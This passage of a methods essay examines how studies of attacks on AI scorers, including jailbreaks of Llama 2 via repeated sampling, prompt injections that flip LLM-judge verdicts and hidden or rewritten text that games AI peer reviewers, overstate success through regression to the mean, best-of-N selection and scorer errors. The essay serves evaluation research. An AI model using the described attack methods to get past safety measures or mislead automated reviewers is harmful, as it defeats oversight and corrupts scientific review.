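The vocabulary rewrites offer a better stand-in. They changed the whole paper, yet they moved the average rating by less than 0.02 points in either direction. Li and colleagues did not design them as a control, and they may have helped some papers and harmed others, but they give an idea of what happens to low-rated papers after a rewrite with no average effect:

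| Outcome | Prompt | More emphasis on evidence | Vocabulary rewrites (both directions) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain, papers first rated 1 to 3 | Standard | +1.05 | +0.77 | 0.28 |
| Average gain, papers first rated 1 to 3 | Strict | +1.34 | +0.86 | 0.48 |
| Share reaching 6, papers first rated 4 to 5 | Standard | 35.8% | 24.0% | 11.8 points |
| Share reaching 6, papers first rated 4 to 5 | Strict | 28.0% | 16.0% | 12.0 points |

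By this estimate, the emphasis on evidence accounts for between a quarter and a little over two-fifths of the apparent success among low-rated papers. The rest would probably have happened anyway. A study that tested only papers rated just below the pass mark could have reported a 36% success rate under the standard prompt, even though two-thirds of those successes would have occurred without an effective attack.

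It is harder to tell whether the remaining gain is undeserved. The rewriters could change captions, tables and the interpretation of results, and the instructions did not require each sentence to keep its exact meaning. The reviewers' secondary scores suggest that the extra emphasis did more than make the papers clearer. Under the standard prompt, the two evidence versions differed by 0.02 points on presentation, 0.22 on contribution and 0.16 on soundness, whereas one would expect clarity alone to affect presentation most. But a reader who finds the key comparison more easily may also have good reason to think the paper sounder. Li and colleagues treat these changes as responses of the reviewer, not as verified changes in merit.

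### Other studies of presentation-only rewriting

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, gave a language model a paper's source file and its AI review and had it rewrite the paper, for about $0.25. They sampled 60 ICLR papers at random and found an average gain of 0.45 points. Because the sample was random, regression to the mean does not bias that average. But they compared each rewritten paper's score with the original's, so the 0.45 includes whatever a neutral rewrite would have gained.

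In their data, AI and human scores correlated at only 0.15, so grouping papers by human rating would hide almost any real link between a paper's AI score and its vulnerability. Scores from different AI reviewers correlated at 0.49, so grouping by a second AI reviewer's score would separate papers better while still excluding the run-to-run noise of the reviewer under attack. This would not remove any wording noise that the two reviewers might share.

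*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) grouped papers by the attacked reviewer's own first verdict. With an ensemble of rewriting strategies, more than half of the attacks on rejected papers succeeded, and the average rating rose by at least 1.25 points. The paper concludes that AI reviewers are "particularly unstable" when they first judge a paper unfavourably. Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern even if the reviewer were equally unstable for all papers. In Li and colleagues' data, the vocabulary rewrites alone raised ratings in the lowest band by about 0.8 points. That figure can't be subtracted from 1.25 because the reviewers and attacks were different. Supporting the paper's conclusion would require a control group of rejected papers with neutral rewrites.

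The same study finds that, among rejected papers, ordinary rewriting succeeds more often on human-written papers than on AI-written ones. But the two kinds of paper are not comparable just because both were rejected. Suppose a reviewer with a reliability of 0.7 gives two papers a 4, one from a population that averages 6 and the other from a population that averages 5. On rescoring, the first should rise by 0.6 points on average and the second by 0.3, even without an attack.

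*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* describes a single paper in detail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first gave it 3 out of 10, then 6 after a revision that left the data sets, methods and numerical results unchanged. A rise of that size can occur even when a revision plays down the evidence. Among Li and colleagues' comparisons of that kind that started at 3 or below, 4 of 64 reached at least 6 under the standard prompt, as did 7 of 352 under the strict one. The text of the reviews is stronger evidence that the revision had an effect. The reviewer first criticised the use of only two data sets, but after the revision called them "complementary data regimes", it repeated that phrase as a strength. Noise would hardly produce that phrase, so the revision clearly influenced the review, though one case can't show how many of the three points came from the revision.

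Much larger average gains have come from revising papers repeatedly in response to an AI reviewer's feedback. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey, cites a success rate of 75.1% and an average gain of 1.21 points for this approach across three reviewers. Li and colleagues tried a simpler version, with one round of feedback and no selection among the results. It raised scores by 0.25 points on average, slightly less than a second rewrite without feedback. Better use of feedback may explain some of the gap between 0.25 and 1.21, but a search that keeps the highest-scoring versions also favours those that scored high by chance.

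## How do repeated attempts and scoring errors inflate success rates?

The running example shows how much an attacker can gain by trying many versions of a text and keeping the highest score. Take a text with a lasting score of 5.5, and ignore rounding, so that it passes only if its score reaches 6.0. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.82, so a neutral rewrite passes if its luck is at least 0.5/0.82 = 0.61 standard deviations. This happens 27% of the time. The chance that ten neutral rewrites all fail is 0.73¹⁰ = 0.04, so at least one of the ten passes 96% of the time. (With rounding, the same figures apply to a text with a lasting score of 5.)

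The best of the ten scores averages 1.26 points above the lasting score, because the highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the centre. More tries bring larger gains:

| Neutral rewrites | Chance that at least one passes | Average gain of the best score | Gain left after rescoring the best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 47% | 0.46 | 0.22 |
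| 5 | 79% | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 96% | 1.26 | 0.59 |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 1.85 | 0.86 |

The last column is lower because both kinds of noise had usually raised the winning version's score. Scoring it again draws new repeat noise, which makes up 53% of the noise variance in this example. The scorer's bias toward that wording remains because the wording hasn't changed.

### When a lucky score is a real success

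Suppose a student can submit ten versions to an automated grader that records the highest mark. The student keeps the whole 1.26 points and passes 96% of the time. The student really does succeed, even though the rewrites only provided more draws.

If the student instead rehearses on a private copy of the grader and submits the highest-scoring version for one official scoring, the official score has new repeat noise. It averages 6.09, and the essay passes about 55% of the time. If the student tells a friend that rewriting works, and the friend rewrites an equally good essay once, the friend's chance of passing is back to 27%.

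A researcher who reports the 96% is therefore right about only the first of the three situations. The fix is to choose the winner with one set of scores and report another set. For the rehearsing student, this means scoring the winning version again and discarding the score that made it the winner. For a claim about the method, it means making new rewrites, ideally of new texts.

Averaging several scores for each version before choosing one also helps, but it removes less of the inflation. If the student scored each of the ten versions ten times, the best average would be 0.91 points above the lasting score, and only 0.09 of that would disappear if the chosen version were rescored. The other 0.82 points come from choosing a favourable wording, so they would not carry over to a new rewrite.

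The same thing happens when researchers choose between attacks. Suppose they test 15 useless attacks on the same 50 texts. Chance gives each attack's average score a standard deviation of 0.82/√50 = 0.12 points, so the best attack will beat the average attack by about 0.20 points. On 50 new texts, its expected advantage is zero. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore distinguish the best attack's success rate on the requests used to choose it from its rate on new requests.

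### Comparing many tries with one

The main example is a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2, a family of models from 2023. The first method left the request unchanged and varied the settings that control how the model picks its words. It drew eight responses at each of 49 settings, 392 in total, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. The second method altered the request and drew a single response. The success rate was 0.89 for the first method and 0.31 for the second, and the original researchers concluded that the first was more effective.

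The success rate for a single try and the rate of at least one success in many tries measure different things. A request that gets a harmful response 1% of the time has a 1 − 0.99³⁹² = 98% chance of getting at least one in 392 independent tries. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing the two rates to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

They then drew 49 responses at every setting. On the larger of two chat models, the success rate of a single response stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. The average can stay the same while successes spread across more requests. A single try succeeds 20% of the time whether 20 requests out of 100 always succeed and the rest never do, or every request succeeds 20% of the time. In the first case, 49 tries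 still produce a success for only 20% of requests, while in the second they almost always produce one. Raising the temperature moved the model from the first pattern towards the second.

Repeated tries can make even unmodified requests look like a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to the smaller chat model 50 times each, at a very high temperature, and the scorer counted at least one success for 83% of them. An earlier study had tested 17 jailbreak methods on that model with about 50 tries each. The best reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. That study's baseline for unmodified requests was only 31%, because it allowed one response per request. The two studies used different scorers, so the gap between 83% and 88% is not very informative, but a baseline of 31% was clearly too easy to beat.

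Many of the requests were harmless, so the 83% does not mean that the model gave dangerous help with most of them. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break the developer's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. The scorer also had 50 chances per request to make a mistake.

In jailbreak research, a repeated attack can count as a success by chance, either because the model eventually gives a harmful response or because the scorer mistakes a harmless response for a harmful one. More attempts make both more likely. A harmful response on the 73rd attempt is a real success because a persistent attacker could use it, but a scoring error only inflates the measured success rate.

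Nguyen and colleagues give a rough idea of how much of the increase from repeated attempts is real and how much is scoring error. They sent 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2 at an ordinary temperature. With one response per request, none of their three scorers counted any successes. With 100 responses per request, the success rate was 100% by the keyword method, 80% by the trained classifier and 50% by the language model using the StrongREJECT rubric. It was about 42% by an informal reading of the responses. Repeated attempts therefore exposed real failures that a single attempt had missed, but the keyword method and the classifier counted roughly twice as many as the informal reading did.

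The number of tries can also change which attack looks best. In another of their experiments, a method that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 responses per request, while a fictional-story method succeeded on 32% with one response per request. When both were limited to five responses, the rewriting method succeeded on 16% and the story method on 66%. The limit on responses may not explain the whole reversal, because the rewriting method also went from five separate searches to one.

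The formula 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ converts a single-try success rate p into a rate for N tries only if every item is equally difficult. By this formula, the story method's 32% would become 85% after five tries, but the observed figure was 66%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports a clearer example from mathematics, in which a small Llama 3 model solved the average problem 27% of the time. The formula would then give 96% of problems solved at least once in ten tries. The solve rates of the individual problems imply only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

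*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows for such differences by giving each harmful request its own unknown success probability. However, it treats the attack, the target model and the scorer as a single random process, so the estimated probability includes false positives, and a forecast for more tries will include more of them.

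### Correcting a success rate for the scorer's mistakes

If we know how often a scorer makes each kind of mistake, we can estimate the true success rate from the measured one. We first consider one response per request, and write TPR and FPR for the scorer's true and false positive rates.

Suppose an attack really succeeds on 100 of 1,000 requests, and the scorer has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%. It flags 90 of the 100 successes and 270 of the 900 failures. The measured rate is therefore 360/1,000 = 36%, when the true rate is 10%. This is the earlier formula for the reported rate:

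measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same error rates to show that scoring errors can make a measured success rate too high or too low. An attack that never works has a measured rate of 30%. At a true rate of 75%, the two kinds of error cancel out. Above 75%, the measured rate is too low, so a true rate of 95% is measured as 87%.

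Solving the equation for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the example, this is (0.36 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 0.10. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the method to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the threshold instead of the result. A developer who tolerates a true failure rate of 10% would accept a measured rate of up to 36% from this scorer.

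If the scorer makes errors at the same rates on two attacks, it can't reverse their order, but it shrinks the difference between them. For example, true success rates of 10% and 20% could be measured as 36% and 42%.

In practice, researchers have to estimate the error rates from responses that people have labelled, and the correction magnifies any mistake in the estimates. Lee and colleagues derive a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Suppose the rates of 90% and 30% come from 100 labelled successes and 100 labelled failures. Their variance formula then gives the corrected rate of 10% a margin of about 13 points either way, even if the attack study is so large that it adds no uncertainty, so the data would be compatible with an attack that never works.

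Lee and colleagues also show that when most attacks fail, most of the labels should go to failures, because the main uncertainty is in the false positive rate. In this example, dividing the same 200 labels between 186 failures and 14 successes would cut the margin to about 10 points.

Their method works even if the labelled set and the attack study have different shares of successes, but it assumes that the error rates are the same in both. An attack can easily change those rates by making responses stranger or harder to read, so the labelled responses should come from the same attack and target model as the study.

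In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) tested this with questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist. Six chatbots answered under six conditions, and an automatic scorer counted answers that made unsupported claims. The scorer agreed with a reference rater on 92% of 288 answers, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across conditions. With only 48 answers per condition, chance could explain much of that range, and the reference rater was itself a language model.

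In one comparison, the scorer found unsupported claims in 51.0% of answers after a follow-up message insisting that the invented thing existed, and in 39.7% after a neutral follow-up. Correcting each condition with its own error rates gave 40.3% and 37.2%, which reduced the difference from 11.3 points to 3.2. When the reference rater read all the answers, the difference was 7.0 points, so the correction was right to reduce the difference but reduced it too much. The 95% interval for the corrected difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points. Crayton therefore prefers rating matched answers directly when a study has the resources.

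### False positives over many tries

Most studies that allow many tries count an item as a success if the scorer flags any of its responses. Each failed response is then another chance for a false positive. If a scorer wrongly flags 5% of failures, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false "success" in 50 tries is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%.

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that, over repeated attempts, even a 1% false positive rate gives an attack that never works a measured success rate of 39.5%. That rate would make it look like one of the strongest attacks in the literature.

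The correction formula helps little here. With a false positive rate of 92% per item, it divides by at most 0.08, so an error of one percentage point in the measured rate becomes about 13 points in the corrected rate. Nguyen and colleagues recommend validating the whole procedure, including how it selects responses and combines verdicts, because a scorer that is accurate on single responses may be much less accurate when used in a search.

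The 92% depends on the errors being independent. At the other extreme, the scorer might always misread the responses to 5% of the requests and never misread the others. The false success rate would then stay at 5% however many tries the attack had. To get values in between, give each request its own false positive rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) with an average of 5%:

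| Correlation between two verdicts on the same request | Requests with a false "success" in 50 tries |
|---|---|
| 0 | 92% |
| 0.09 | 60% |
| 0.33 | 30% |
| 1 | 5% |

Correlated scoring errors slow the build-up of false successes, but they also make false successes harder to remove by using another scorer. According to Iyengar, a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark fooled at least six of eight language-model scorers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine scorers. By a standard formula, nine such scorers are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

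Majority votes can make a "success" verdict less trustworthy. Suppose 10% of failures are each scored as successes 80% of the time, and the rest are always scored correctly. A single scoring wrongly flags 8% of all failures as successes, but a majority vote over many scorings flags nearly 10%. Voting might also raise the share of real successes flagged from 95% to 100%. False positives then grow by about a quarter and true positives by only about a twentieth, so failures make up a larger share of the flagged responses. Iyengar proves that when the number of tries is large, this comparison of growth rates determines whether voting helps. In his data, voting lowered the attainable precision on the mathematics benchmark but not on a set of science questions.

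Precision is the share of flagged responses that are real successes, and it limits what a search can deliver. Suppose 1% of responses are real successes, and the scorer flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 responses it flags 90 successes and 495 failures, so its precision is 15%. If all requests are alike and errors are independent, an attack that stops at the first flagged response within 50 tries would produce these results:

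- The scorer reports a success for 95% of requests.
- The model would give at least one harmful response in 50 tries to about 40% of requests.
- The response that the attack hands over is really harmful for about 15% of requests.

More tries would raise the first two figures towards 100%, but the third can't go above 15.4%. Iyengar derives this ceiling for the case where the system picks a flagged response at random, and picking the first one gives the same result.

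When requests differ in difficulty, a success after many attempts is less likely to be real than one after a few. The same scorer's precision is 95% when half the responses to a request are harmful, but only 15% when 1% are. Requests that often produce harmful responses usually succeed within a few attempts, so those that succeed only after many attempts are mostly ones that rarely produce them. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this pattern in code that passed its tests but still had bugs.

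Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, tested whether accepted answers to mathematics problems are wrong more often when more attempts are needed. They grouped problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected answer, and had human experts reassess a sample of the accepted ones. The experts found that 28% of these were wrong when two attempts were enough, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. Two language models that reassessed the answers also found more errors in the groups that took more attempts, but they put the error rate for five to eight attempts at only 24% and 13%. Using either model as a second scorer would therefore have missed at least half of the errors the experts found in that group.

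When a scorer's verdicts guide the search, reporting the result with a different scorer removes errors specific to the first but not errors the two share. In the method with 392 responses, one model picked the response and another gave the verdict, but the two had been trained in the same way on similar data. When Chouldechova and colleagues used the second model for both steps, the success rate was only modestly higher.

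### How bad are the scorers in *A Coin Flip for Safety*?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* used human labels to measure the effect of false positives. The study ran five attacks on four target models, using 100 harmful requests. One attack, Best-of-N, makes small random changes to a request, draws up to 10,000 responses and keeps the one that a scorer rates most harmful. A version of StrongREJECT scored all the responses from the five attacks, and people then labelled 6,642 that it had flagged as successes.

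The labellers considered 1,437 of these flagged responses (22%) harmful, so more than three-quarters of the "success" verdicts in the sample were false. The paper's text swaps the percentages, giving 78% harmful and 22% harmless, but the counts and the statement that labels became rarer from harmless to harmful both support 22%. The figure depends on the mix of attacks and models, but it is strong evidence that this scorer's verdicts can't be trusted without checking. Labelling only flagged responses is enough here, because precision concerns only those.

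It is a problem for the paper's best-known claim, that scorers perform close to chance. To test this, the researchers ran four other scorers on 2,746 of the labelled responses, split evenly between harmful and harmless for each combination of attack and model. Guessing would be right half the time. The average accuracy was 57% or 53% (the paper gives both figures), and one scorer ranged from 45% to 58% on unmodified requests to two different models.

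Every harmless response in this test had already fooled StrongREJECT. The plain refusals, which almost any scorer recognises, were gone. A simple example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are 1,000 responses:

- 100 are harmful, and every scorer flags 90% of them.
- 800 are plain refusals, and no scorer flags any.
- 100 are harmless but look like compliance, and every scorer flags 80% of them.

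A second scorer correctly scores 90 + 800 + 20 = 910 of the 1,000 responses, or 91%. The same scorer's accuracy falls to 55%, close to chance, if we keep only the responses that the first scorer flagged and balance them so that half are harmful. Even if the two scorers' errors are otherwise independent, the second correctly scores 90% of the harmful half but only 20% of the harmless half.

In Crayton's data, the automatic scorer's precision also depended on the sample. After neutral follow-ups, it was 67% in a sample enriched with difficult cases and 96% in a representative one, though both figures are uncertain. The JailbreakBench scorer was right 85.5% of the time in Mu's comparison, which included responses it had not flagged.

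The near-chance result therefore shows that these scorers are poor at separating StrongREJECT's real successes from its false ones, which they would have to do if a researcher used them to check its verdicts. It is weak evidence of how often they are right about all the output of an attack. Changing the threshold for a "success" would not have helped much, because one of the four scorers barely separated harmful from harmless responses at any threshold when scoring one model's output.

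The same selection also affects the finding that responses did not become more harmful as an attack progressed. The researchers labelled only flagged responses at every stage, which they acknowledge probably raised the share of harmful responses at the start. Responses overall could therefore have become more harmful during an attack even if those flagged by StrongREJECT did not.

The researchers also can't tell how many real successes StrongREJECT missed, because they labelled only the responses it flagged. They explain that labelling unflagged responses would be very inefficient, since nearly all are refusals. Without those labels, they can estimate the scorer's precision but not its TPR or FPR, so they can't apply the correction formula. Instead, they multiply each attack's measured success rate by the scorer's precision for that attack. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success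 rate before this adjustment and the lowest after it.

For single responses, multiplying the measured success rate by the scorer's precision gives the rate of *detected* real successes. In the example with 1,000 responses, the first scorer flags 170, a measured rate of 17%, with a precision of 90/170 = 53%. The product is 9%, which must be divided by the TPR of 0.9 to give the true rate of 10%. If the scorer misses more successes for some attacks than for others, the precision-adjusted rates can rank the attacks in the wrong order.

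The adjustment has a larger problem with Best-of-N, because the success rate counts requests with at least one flagged response, while precision is measured on single responses. Suppose the precision is 20% and the scorer flags ten responses to one request. The adjustment gives that request a 20% chance of success. But if the scorer's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten responses is harmful is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%. If the scorer makes the same mistake on all ten, the chance stays near 20%.

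The paper shows that getting at least one harmful response becomes more likely as the number of flagged responses rises, but that Best-of-N needs considerably more flagged responses than some other attacks. Its fall from first to last place therefore applies to an attacker who takes one flagged response and trusts the scorer. An attacker who reads all the flagged responses would do better, but the adjusted rates don't show by how much. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first, which would let human readers measure the improvement directly.

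## What should an attacked input be compared with?

Suppose an attack rewrites a text and really adds 0.5 points to its score. In the running example, a researcher tests it on the quarter of texts that first scored below 5. The measured effect depends on which score the researcher subtracts:

| Compared with | Average of the comparison | Average after the attack | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
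| Unaltered text, first scoring | 4.10 | 5.17 | 1.07 |
| Unaltered text, second scoring | 4.40 | 5.17 | 0.77 |
| Neutral rewrite | 4.67 | 5.17 | 0.50 |

If an attacked input is compared with the original's first score, regression to the mean inflates the measured effect. Scoring the original again and using the second score as the baseline removes the part of this inflation caused by repeat noise. Using the score of a neutral rewrite instead also removes the part caused by wording noise.

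If the researcher tests the whole batch, all three comparisons give the right average. The success rate still needs a control, because 34% of texts gain at least a point after a neutral rewrite.

### Scoring the unaltered text again

Scoring an unchanged input a second time takes little work, but the result is easy to misread. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) planted wrong numbers in 60 research papers and had three language models review them on a scale from 0 to 100. Five wrong numbers lowered the average score by less than 3.5 points. With two of the models, two reviews of the same unchanged paper differed by 3.8 to 4.8 points.

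An author who gets one review therefore can't tell such a fall from noise. The fall in the average may still be real, because averaging over 60 papers removes most of the noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, a typical difference of 4.8 points means a standard deviation of about 6, and the average of 60 such differences has a standard deviation of 6/√60 ≈ 0.8. An average fall of 3 points would be nearly four times that.

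### Neutral rewrites

Repeat noise can be a small part of the problem. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 919 medical exam questions. Its answer changed in 14.9% of cases when they swapped the patient's gender and in 14.1% when they only reworded one sentence.

They also re-examined a published test of how models triage patients, using two Llama models. Of 24 combinations of change, question and model, 14 had effects larger than the noise from repeated runs, but only two of those were clearly larger than the effect of a paraphrase. A study that used only repeated runs as its control would therefore have reported 14 findings instead of two. These models answered questions instead of scoring texts, and with only 100 cases the test could have missed modest effects.

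The control has to change about as much of the text as the attack does. In the same study, paraphrases that changed 5% of the text altered 6% of the answers to one question, and paraphrases that changed 60% altered 14%. A control that changes less text than the attack leaves some wording noise in the estimate, and one that changes more removes too much.

A full rewrite is a poor control for attacks that only add a sentence. In the running example, suppose the added sentence doesn't change how the scorer rates the original wording. The attacked texts would then average 4.40 + 0.50 = 4.90. Subtracting the full rewrite's average of 4.67 would give an effect of 0.23, less than half the true 0.50. A better control is the original text with a harmless sentence added in the same place. Yang and colleagues used a similar control alongside their paraphrases.

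The choice of rewriter also matters. In *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o damaged 508 accepted conference papers in three ways. GPT-4o then acted as a meta-reviewer, which reads the paper, the human reviews and the authors' reply before giving an overall score from 1 to 10. With one of the three prompts, scores rose by 0.47 points for papers given exaggerated claims, 0.48 for those with technical details removed and 0.47 for those given typos and disorganised text.

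The three kinds of damage are so different that their equal gains probably have a shared cause. The researchers suggest that the model prefers text it wrote itself. A neutral rewrite by GPT-4o would test this. If that rewrite also gained about 0.47, the damage itself would have made no difference. However, when GPT-4o reviewed the damaged papers without the human reviews and the reply, its overall scores fell by 0.04 to 0.07. A general preference for its own text should have raised those scores too, so this is some evidence against the suggestion.

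### Random text and shuffled text

A prompt injection is text placed in the input to steer the model that reads it. Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025), in *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, tested injections on two small language models that judge which of two chatbot answers is better, using answers from a public data set of human comparisons. The researchers added an injection to the end of one answer and counted a success if the verdict switched to that answer.

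| Appended text | Success rate, Qwen2.5-3B | Success rate, Falcon3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Random text of the same length | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Successful attack text, shuffled | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Handwritten appeal | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Text optimised to change the judge's reasoning | 15.2% | 16.7% |
| Text optimised to change the verdict | 31.2% | 32.4% |

The random text controls for noise, extra length and the disruption of odd text at the end of an answer. Together these account for less than two percentage points. The shuffled text also contains the attack's vocabulary, which adds about 1.6 points. The remaining 28 or 29 points of the strongest attack's effect depend on the order of its words and symbols. That order need not mean anything to a human reader, because an automated search chose the text for its effect on the judge.

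Maloyan and colleagues name the data set but not the number of pairs they used. A rate of 1.2% requires at least about 80 attempts, since one success in fewer attempts would give a higher rate. Even with 80, the strongest attack would have succeeded 25 times and its shuffled version about twice, a difference far too large to be chance. But shuffled and random text could differ by a single success, so the effect of vocabulary is uncertain.

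The controls had fewer tries than the attack. The search tested many candidate texts for each pair and kept what worked, whereas the description of the random control mentions no search. If every pair were equally easy to flip and the tries were independent, 31 random texts per pair would be enough to match the attack:

1 − (1 − 0.012)³¹ = 31%.

In reality a few nearly tied pairs probably produce most of the random successes, so random search would do worse than this. The experiment shows that an attacker who can search the judge's responses can often change its verdict, which is a real weakness. It doesn't show how much of the 31% comes from searching cleverly and how much from trying many times.

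Random text may also be too weak a control because adding nonsense to the end of an answer makes it worse, and a competent judge should be unlikely to switch to a worse answer. A fluent but irrelevant sentence might flip more verdicts.

### Answers with no content

A constant answer is the same text submitted for every question. If it has no content, any score above the minimum is undeserved, and nobody has to judge whether the quality changed. Some studies use constant answers as the attack, but they are also useful as a baseline because they show what score an answer can get without any content.

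*When Reject Turns into Accept* (Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) tested AI reviewers on 200 documents, including 30 conference templates with headings and formatting instructions but no research. An AI reviewer that accepts a template after an attack has clearly made a mistake. But some reviewers might have accepted it anyway, so researchers need the template's score without the attack before they can attribute the mistake to the attack.

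A related check is a positive control, a change that *should* move the score, such as removing the content from real papers. Nguyen and Bagci deleted the experiments section and every table. Out of 100 points, this lowered the score by about 6 with the largest model, 2.5 with the middle one and nothing with the smallest. If a reviewer's score doesn't change when all the evidence is removed, its stable scores under attack are no sign of good judgement. Nguyen and Bagci had planned to count a reviewer in their main test only if the deletion lowered its score by at least 10 points. None of the three qualified, so they report that test as inconclusive.

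Dev and colleagues include both kinds of control in their test suite. They rewrite some answers to clearly violate the rubric, which should change the verdict, and reformat or paraphrase others, which should leave it unchanged.

### Treatment and control with AI reviewers

In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran several treatment-and-control tests on 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. They drew 25 papers at random from each of the conference's four decision categories, which ranged from rejection to the most prestigious kind of acceptance. Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 scored the papers from 0 to 10.

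One test has a neutral rewrite. The researchers reworded each paper's key claims in a cautious, a neutral and a bold version, and compared all three with the original:

| Version | Score shift, Gemini 2.5 | Score shift, GPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | −0.52 | −0.26 |
| Neutral | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| Bold | −0.10 | −0.24 |

The 95% intervals for the neutral versions run from −0.11 to +0.05 and from −0.15 to +0.01, so rewording alone had little effect on average. Subtracting the neutral shift leaves a shift of −0.49 for caution with Gemini and −0.19 with GPT.

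Wang and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers penalise caution, and report that the bold versions scored nearly the same as the originals. Gemini's scores fit this, but GPT penalised boldness almost as much as caution (−0.17 after subtracting the neutral shift). GPT's scores may have fallen because the claims moved away from the original tone in either direction. However, the neutral version may have changed less text than the other two, because a paper whose claims are already neutral needs few edits.

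A second test has no neutral control. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to the reviewer's instructions that attributed the paper to either a leading or a little-known laboratory. With Gemini, the leading laboratory raised scores by 0.21 and the little-known one lowered them by 0.85. The difference of 1.06 points is good evidence that prestige affects scores. They also conclude that the penalty for low prestige is much larger than the reward for high prestige. But the baseline instructions had no sentence about the laboratory. If adding any such sentence lowered scores by 0.32, the reward and the penalty would both be 0.53. Testing a sentence that names an ordinary laboratory would show whether the penalty is really larger.

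In a third test, the reviewer received a reply to its criticisms that was confident but offered no new evidence. Scores rose by 0.42 points with Gemini and 0.65 with GPT, and no paper's score fell. Independent noise would have lowered some scores, so it can't explain the result. The second score wasn't an independent draw, because the model was continuing the same conversation. The test can't show whether the confidence mattered, because a polite reply with no argument, followed by a request for a final score, might have raised scores too.

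### Which texts to attack

Sahoo and colleagues studied how often hidden text turns a rejection into an acceptance. They tested 15 attacks on 13 models, which scored each document out of 35. Their design includes an unaltered baseline and papers that the conference had accepted or rejected, but they describe no control with harmless hidden text.

For the largest effects, this omission hardly matters. One attack raised Mistral Small's acceptance rate by 86 percentage points, while another, hidden in the same way, lowered it by 11.5, so the mere presence of hidden text can't explain both changes. The omission matters more for the small effects. With Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 attacks left the acceptance rate unchanged and two raised it by 2 points, which is one paper out of 50. A second scoring of the unaltered papers might have produced the same change.

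The study's acceptance rates are net figures, but two of the three components of its combined vulnerability index count only upward movement. One counts rises in score and treats every fall as zero. In the running example, it would give a neutral rewrite an average "rise" of 0.46 points, although the mean score shift is zero. The other counts only changes from fail to pass, so it would include the 12% of texts that a neutral rewrite moves in that direction.

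The third component doesn't subtract the baseline. A paper that the conference rejected, and that the AI reviewer scores 20 out of 35 both before and after the attack, still adds 0.14 to an index that runs from 0 to 1. A lenient reviewer therefore looks vulnerable even when the attack has no effect.

A study that wants to test only weak texts has two good ways to choose them.

Researchers can **select texts by an independent label**, such as a human decision or another scorer's mark, as long as its errors are unrelated to those of the scorer under attack. Suppose a human grade correlates at 0.5 with the scores in the running example, and the researcher takes the quarter of texts with the lowest grades. Their average score is 5.05, and it stays the same when the scorer marks them again. The drawback is that many of these texts already pass. If the researcher then keeps only those that the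 scorer failed, regression to the mean returns.

**Selection and measurement can use separate scores.** The researcher uses the first score to choose the texts and then discards it. If the attack rewrites the text, the baseline is a new score for a neutral rewrite. If the attack only adds something, the baseline is a new score for the original with a harmless addition. This method requires one more scoring per text, but it ensures that the scorer has given every text in the study a failing score at least once.

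A study that isn't specifically about weak texts can avoid the problem by sampling at random, as *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* did.

### Treating the attack and the control alike

The simplest design gives every text both an attacked and a control version. This is sometimes impossible, for example when a live grading system accepts only one submission per text. Researchers should then choose at random which texts to attack. In a small study, it helps to randomise separately within groups of weak, average and strong texts, as judged by an independent grade.

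Interleaved scoring protects against mistaking a model update for an effect of the attack. The researcher scores all the versions of a text one after another, in random order, so an update can separate the versions of at most one or two texts.

The control also needs as many tries as the attack. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched for small edits that raised an AI reviewer's total score over eight aspects of a paper, such as clarity and originality. A search took 25 to 69 queries on average, depending on the attack and the model. They counted a search as successful if the total rose by at least one point, and reported success rates of 71% to 92% and average rises of 2.4 to 4.7 points.

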